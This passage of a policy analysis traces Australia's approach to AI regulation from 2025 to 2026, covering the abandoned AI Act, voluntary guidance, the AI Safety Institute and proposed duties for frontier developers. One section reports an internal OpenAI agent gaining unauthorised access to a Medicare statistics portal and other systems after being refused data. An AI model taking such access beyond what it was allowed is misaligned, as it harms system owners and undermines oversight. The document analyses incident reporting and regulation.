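Husic left the ministry in May 2025 through what ABC News (2026) called a factional deal, so his removal is not in itself evidence of a change in AI policy. In June he was still calling for an AI Act but did not know if it would happen that term, according to InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector*. Ayres was more cautious and was not ready to commit to major decisions without more consultation, according to The Nightly's *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn't hold Australia back*.

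In August, two weeks after the Commission's interim report, Treasurer Jim Chalmers held a meeting on economic reform. He said the government would review gaps in AI regulation before considering a separate Act. Riley, in *News Wrap*, wrote that this seemed to continue two years of similar work under Husic. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported the same week that the government was moving to drop the idea of an AI Act and that Labor MPs were split.

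The decision became public with the *National AI Plan* on 2 December. In *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, Ayres called relying on existing law "the safest option". When Ferguson asked what had persuaded him, he said the government had worked through a process and was watching other countries, but he cited no particular finding. He gave a more specific reason in *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, arguing that one giant law could blur which agency was responsible for what. He did not rule out further regulation.

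Written answers to Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators question departments about spending, confirmed that DISR would not set up the permanent AI advisory body funded in the 2024 budget (Startup Daily, *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan*, 2025). The department had spent 15 months and nearly A$200,000 narrowing almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12, according to documents released under a Senate order (Sadler, *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*, 2026). Officials were told to attribute the decision to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI".

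An email released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that on 27 November 2025, five days before the plan came out, an adviser to Ayres was still waiting for final edits from the Prime Minister's office and the office of Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister. The email doesn't reveal what either office changed.

The reasons for the decision are disputed. Husic told ABC News in June 2026 that the government had "blinked" because it feared a fight with US President Donald Trump, who was already attacking Australia's social media laws. Ayres denied this and cited the ban on social media accounts for under-16s as proof that the government would regulate large technology companies. Husic knew the politics well, but he had been out of the ministry for months when the government announced its decision.

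The Montreal AI Ethics Institute linked the retreat to industry feedback that the guardrails could harm productivity. Industry clearly pressed for the retreat, but that does not prove its pressure caused the decision. The government refused another of the industry's main requests, a copyright exception for training AI models.

### What replaced them

The National AI Centre published its voluntary *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025. It condenses the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard into six practices, which cover accountability, impacts, risk management, sharing information, testing and human control. It comes with templates that a small firm can edit, and the government is paying for a million places on a short online course based on it.

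*Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the department's plan, leaves each regulator in charge of AI in its own field, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. Much of the chapter lists work that other departments had already begun, including reviews of health care, privacy and copyright law. It also mentions possible further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

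On 1 April 2026, 16 months after the Senate committee's final report, the Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply. The government answered by theme and did not directly accept or reject the committee's first recommendation, a dedicated AI law. It repeated that existing laws would "remain the foundation", which amounts to a rejection for now. Jay, in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, complained that the reply ignored the misuse of highly capable models and the possibility of losing control of them.

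The reply also described a change to the Privacy Act that starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Act will have to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of largely automated decisions they make about people, and what personal information they use. This puts a small part of the guardrails into law. However, the guardrails would have required organisations to notify people directly, and a rejected job applicant may never read the employer's privacy policy.

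Six ministers then announced a set of consumer safety priorities, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates to 20 July. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, listed five:

| Area | What the government undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Online safety | Legislate a digital duty of care, under which AI companies must design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance |
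| Privacy | Consult on a second round of reforms |
| Workplaces | Pursue AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions |
| Consumer law | Examine options on retail surveillance pricing and on AI agents that shop for people |
| Government decisions | Develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies |

Only the first is a promise to legislate, and the government had already made that promise by April. The duty of care is still significant because it would require companies to act before anyone is hurt. DISR had wanted the guardrails to require this too, but this duty will come through online safety law.

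### Does existing law cover the harms?

The government's best evidence is the Treasury's 2025 review of AI and consumer law. According to the plan, the review found that people have the same strong protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else, and that there were only "minor opportunities" to clarify the rules.

One of those clarifications, to the law's definition of "manufacturer", is more than minor. According to the Productivity Commission, the Treasury found that the definition may need to change to make clear what each business in the AI supply chain must do. The TGA found a similar problem in its own legislation. If an AI product injures someone, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built the product or the one that sold it. DISR had designed the guardrails partly to close this gap.

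The review also covers only the relationship between consumers and suppliers. The 10,000 applicants in the hypothetical hiring case bought nothing, so strong consumer guarantees would not help them. They would depend mainly on discrimination law, and would first have to suspect that the tool had treated them unfairly. *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI*, an article reposted by ARPS Media, objected to leaving individuals to take on well-resourced corporations in this way.

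Critics found other gaps. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and that updating it was probably the biggest single step the government could take. Reforming an existing law fits the government's approach, but only if the government carries out the reform. The research centre ADM+S told the Commission that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely hard to apply to them. On this view, the guardrails would have supported existing law by giving regulators and courts the test results and records they need. The Commission replied that this was not true of all laws, and that only a gap review could identify where the guardrails would help.

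Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports a survey of 64 experts that covered the newest AI risks. About 86% thought current measures inadequate against the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 80% said the same of AI agents that act without authority. An advocacy group published these figures, which record opinions and do not measure how often the law fails.

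Academics were also divided. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quoted one who compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan because AI has so many uses. Ayres told ABC News that he was not persuaded an Act written in 2026 would be adequate for 2027. DISR had tried to solve the problem of legislation becoming outdated by using broad principles. Ayres's objection would also apply to changes in existing laws.

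In July 2026 his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, divided the risks into two tiers, according to Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026). Existing regulators would continue to handle everyday harms, while the risks of frontier systems formed a separate tier. But on 20 August Parliament appointed a joint committee to review, among other things, whether existing laws are adequate.

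### Does voluntary guidance work?

The 2024 Responsible AI Index, which Allens cited, implies that at least 49% of organisations wrongly believed they were following the ethics principles. This suggests that a firm's confidence in its own practices is a poor guide to what it does. The result does not show that the newer *Guidance for AI Adoption* has failed, because it predates that guidance, which is shorter and easier for a small firm to use.

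Surveys of this kind can show which practices firms say they have and, if repeated with the same questions, whether the answers are changing, but not whether a firm tests its tools well or whether fewer people suffer harm. The same caution applies to the submissions from large companies, including Microsoft, Telstra and Commonwealth Bank, that the Commission cited as evidence that big organisations already do much of what the guardrails require. In these submissions the companies describe their own conduct, in some cases to the officials deciding whether to regulate it.

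Independent checks would provide better evidence. An auditor could compare how equally qualified men and women fare under the hiring tools of employers that follow the guidance and employers that don't. If employers had no duty to keep records, the auditor would have to rely on volunteers, and employers with the worst tools would have the least reason to take part.

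## The case for binding rules on frontier AI companies

Supporters of a third approach want binding duties for the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and would leave other uses of AI to existing law. A regulator can investigate a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device once it is in use, but it cannot see what a frontier model does while its developer is training and testing it. If something goes wrong at that stage, outsiders may learn about it only when the company tells them. The Australian government adopted this approach in 2026, after setting up a body to study frontier models.

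### The AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the *National AI Plan*. The government planned to open the institute inside DISR in early 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the institute's tasks are to assess new AI capabilities, publish research, advise on where laws need updating and coordinate action across government.

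The plan's safety chapter, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, separates "upstream" risks from "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from a model's abilities and how its developer built and trained it, and the institute produces its own technical findings on them. Downstream harms happen to people when someone uses an AI system. Here the institute mostly passes information to departments and regulators, which report gaps in the law back to it.

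The announcement promised the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The plan reduced this to supporting the regulators that already enforce those laws. Neither document gives the institute the power to inspect a model or fine a company, and neither states its budget or staff numbers.

Progress was slow at first. In a commentary for the research centre ADM+S on 22 July 2026, almost eight months after the announcement, Fraser (2026) described the appointment of a general manager as recent. Two months later, the institute was helping to review a security breach by an American company's AI agent.

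Australia was working with other countries on AI safety before it had its own AI safety institute. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023 and contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. It is a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network. Members collaborate on testing advanced systems, which is useful to a country where few people build them, but membership does not oblige any company to provide a model for testing.

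### The Prime Minister's department takes the lead

On 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced planned laws called the "Australian Standards for AI". In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese said they would require the next generation of large data centres to pay for new power supply and grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and limit their water use. Companies also could not train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controlled the use and its price.

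This first version included little on frontier safety. The Prime Minister's accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, mentions safety as one of several requirements that companies would be able to verify more easily. Albanese also said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. A commentary published by ADM+S described the standards as a good starting point but called for much more work on misinformation, deepfakes and health apps that give unsafe results.

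On the same day, Albanese established the Office of AI in his own department. He said the government had so far dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and now needed to coordinate. Seven months earlier, the *National AI Plan* had presented it as a strength that each agency regulated AI in its own field. Albanese left those powers with the agencies but no longer thought they were enough.

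The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* gives the office two jobs: to design and legislate the new standards, and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The office therefore has to attract frontier companies while writing rules for them.

DISR kept the National AI Centre and its voluntary guidance, and the department's ministers, Ayres and Charlton, work with the office on the standards. DISR also shares the lead with the foreign affairs department on a planned strategy for Australia's international work on AI. But it lost the central role in designing AI law. The Prime Minister's department is better placed than DISR to win the agreement of other departments, which DISR had also needed.

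### The Medicare portal incident

The standards might have stayed mainly about data centres and copyright if an OpenAI agent had not broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November at Senator Fatima Payman's request.

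The agent was an internal OpenAI system that could carry out tasks by itself and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 19 June, it was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

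The delay had three parts:

| Period in 2026 | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI found and recorded the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia had the warning, but the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute had not yet heard | 9 days |

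OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia did not notice the warning for almost 36 hours, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though for much less of it than OpenAI was.

Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy but still serious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which collects reports by the Guardian and Reuters. The agent had also reached three other systems. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have responded better.

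### The rapid review and the parliamentary committee

The government ordered a rapid review in September. The Prime Minister's department ran it with the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the government's cyber security bodies. Several of these agencies had taken part in the events they were examining. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny notes that it kept the findings private. Nobody outside government can check whether the evidence supports the recommendations.

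Some of the recommendations are also cautious. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. These incidents include misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Accepting the recommendation commits the government only to considering such reporting, although Albanese promised mandatory rules the same day.

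Recommendation 4 is to give legal protection to companies that report incidents and near misses. This protection is modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that companies share about a cyber attack. Recommendation 8 is for officials to explore criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, or a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

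A company that risks prosecution has a reason to report as little as possible, but a promise not to use the report against the company could make prosecution harder. Parliament could protect the report while still allowing prosecutors to use evidence they obtain elsewhere.

A parliamentary committee was working on the same problem. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament had set up in August with members from both main parties, sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted:

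- independent experts inside leading AI companies, who would report safety findings and incidents
- early access to new models for Australia's security agencies, as a condition of training them in Australia
- an immediate review of the protections on government data

The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government was accused of vetting the inquiry's letter and that one senator was worried about interference.

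The committee's final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations. It supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had by then announced, and a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also proposed payment for creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reported that technology executives thought the report was a solid start if the government acted on it.

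### Six duties and a regulator

On 10 November Albanese extended the planned standards to frontier safety. Companies that develop frontier AI would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the Australian government quickly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, which explain how they handle these risks
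- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties, with what Albanese called "significant penalties" for companies that do the wrong thing. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected civil penalties and a law in early 2027, but the government had not said how large the penalties would be. On 1 December, Information Age still gave 2027 as the year for the law.

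Bot Mutiny's account of the announcement doesn't identify a department or existing agency that would house the regulator. The choice matters because both obvious hosts also promote AI. DISR wants businesses to adopt it, and the Office of AI wants companies to train models in Australia. An independent agency would avoid that conflict, but it would need technical staff, most likely from the AI Safety Institute.

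The duties revive parts of DISR's 2024 proposal for a much smaller group of companies:

| Guardrail in 2024 | What happens to it in the six duties |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Returns in part, through published frameworks, but without named roles or staff training |
| 2. Risk management | Returns for serious risks from the model |
| 3. Data and security | Security returns; checks on the quality and origin of data do not |
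| 4. Testing and monitoring | Testing returns as independent evaluation |
| 5. Human oversight | Absent |
| 6. Informing people | Absent |
| 7. Challenge | Absent |
| 8. Sharing information | Companies report to the government; DISR had wanted developers and deployers to inform each other |
| 9. Records | Not listed, though evaluators would need them |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Independent evaluation replaces part of it, but with no stated standard to meet before release |

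The duty to report incidents to the government is new, since DISR had proposed only that developers of the largest models disclose their training runs. The duty to adapt to new standards is also new, and it addresses Ayres's objection that an Act written in 2026 might be inadequate a year later. The regulator could update the details without waiting for Parliament, although this would leave important decisions to whoever writes the standards.

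The new duties go further than the old proposal in one respect, because their security controls would apply throughout development, including while a company is still testing a model. A conformity assessment just before deployment might have come too late to catch the behaviour of the Medicare agent, which was an internal system.

However, the duty to "allow" evaluation is limited, because none of the six duties covers what happens if an evaluator finds a dangerous ability and the company wants to release the model anyway. The committee's proposal for experts inside companies would give Australia better information, but it would not settle this question either.

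The government will also have to define a frontier company. DISR's 2024 idea of a computing threshold could serve as a starting point, despite its gaps.

### Can Australia bind foreign developers?

A reasonable defence of the *National AI Plan* is that a medium-sized market may be unable to dictate terms to American companies. Albanese replies that AI needs land, energy and computing power, and that Australia can offer all three. In July he argued that the government should set its terms before companies build their data centres, because renegotiating afterwards would be hard.

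The parliamentary committee applied this reasoning to safety when it linked training in Australia to early access for security agencies. In its final report, the committee again supported placing conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country and reserving computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

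But this leverage works only on companies that want to build or train in Australia. A developer can train its models elsewhere and still serve Australian customers, and an agent does not need an Australian data centre to reach an Australian website. Strict conditions could also lead a company to build in another country. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described the government's difficulty in punishing poor safety without discouraging investment.

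Australia may have more influence over AI companies through access to its customers than through access to its land. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the safeguards would apply to companies operating in Australia. A company that earns money from Australian subscribers and government contracts has much more to lose by ignoring the regulator than a developer that releases its models for anyone to download free and has no office or customers in the country.

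Like Ayres, Albanese pointed to the social media ban for under-16s, which also binds foreign companies. He said more than 20 countries had adopted or were adopting age limits of their own. Stark (2026) made the same comparison in *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible* but asked whether the AI rules could work. The ban is good evidence that other governments may follow Australia's lead. It is weaker evidence about regulating frontier AI, because a regulator can check from outside whether a child can open an account but needs access to an AI company to check how it secures an unreleased model.

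Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who had served on DISR's expert group, wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". A fine based on worldwide revenue would meet part of his objection to fines. Prosecuting executives who live in the United States would be difficult without American cooperation.

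At least one company, OpenAI, is not resisting for now. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, Xinhua reported. He also said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. Kwon was speaking soon after an embarrassing breach, and a duty to report is easier to support than a regulator that can act on the reports.

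### Did voluntary disclosure fail?

The incident is good evidence that voluntary disclosure can be slow. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and did so through a public inbox. A legal deadline and a dedicated contact could have removed most of that delay. The government's nine-day delay would also have been shorter if the message had gone to people ready to deal with it.

The longest delay was the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which was up to 54 days. A reporting deadline would have done less to shorten this delay, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not found. Only better monitoring would shorten it. The duties on security controls and serious risks could require such monitoring, but the government has not said whether they will.

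One case also cannot show how often companies stay silent, because incidents they keep secret are not counted. This gap in the evidence is a reason for mandatory reporting. With a clear duty to report and protection for reporting near misses, the government would learn how common such incidents are, which it cannot do while companies choose what to disclose.

The stronger case for new law concerns responsibility. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, which it described as unintentional. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said it should never be possible to argue "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended, so it is hard to apply when an AI agent does something nobody at the company chose. An offence of failing to prevent harm would instead depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions.

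That reasoning is close to the Productivity Commission's method, which starts from gaps in the law. But the government has left the main question open. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

### What the duties leave to existing law

The employer in the hypothetical hiring case would have no duties under the new scheme. If its hiring tool ran on a frontier model, the developer would have to secure the model and let outsiders evaluate it. The evaluators might test whether the model helps with weapons or cyber attacks, but they would have little reason to examine one employer's shortlist, and nobody would have to tell the rejected applicants that AI had scored them.

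The same is true of a bank that uses AI to refuse loans, or a welfare agency that uses it to stop payments. Many such systems are far too simple to count as frontier AI, but they can still seriously harm the people they assess. The government answers that other rules apply. Financial regulators already publish guidance on AI for banks and insurers, and the consumer safety priorities of July 2026 include a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. But guidance does not give rejected borrowers any new rights, and the framework does not yet exist.

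The parliamentary committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools, according to Dynamic Business. An employer could ignore this encouragement without breaking any of the six duties. Dynamic Business also cites a survey by the payroll company ADP in which only 13% of Australian workers expected AI to improve their job responsibilities over the next year.
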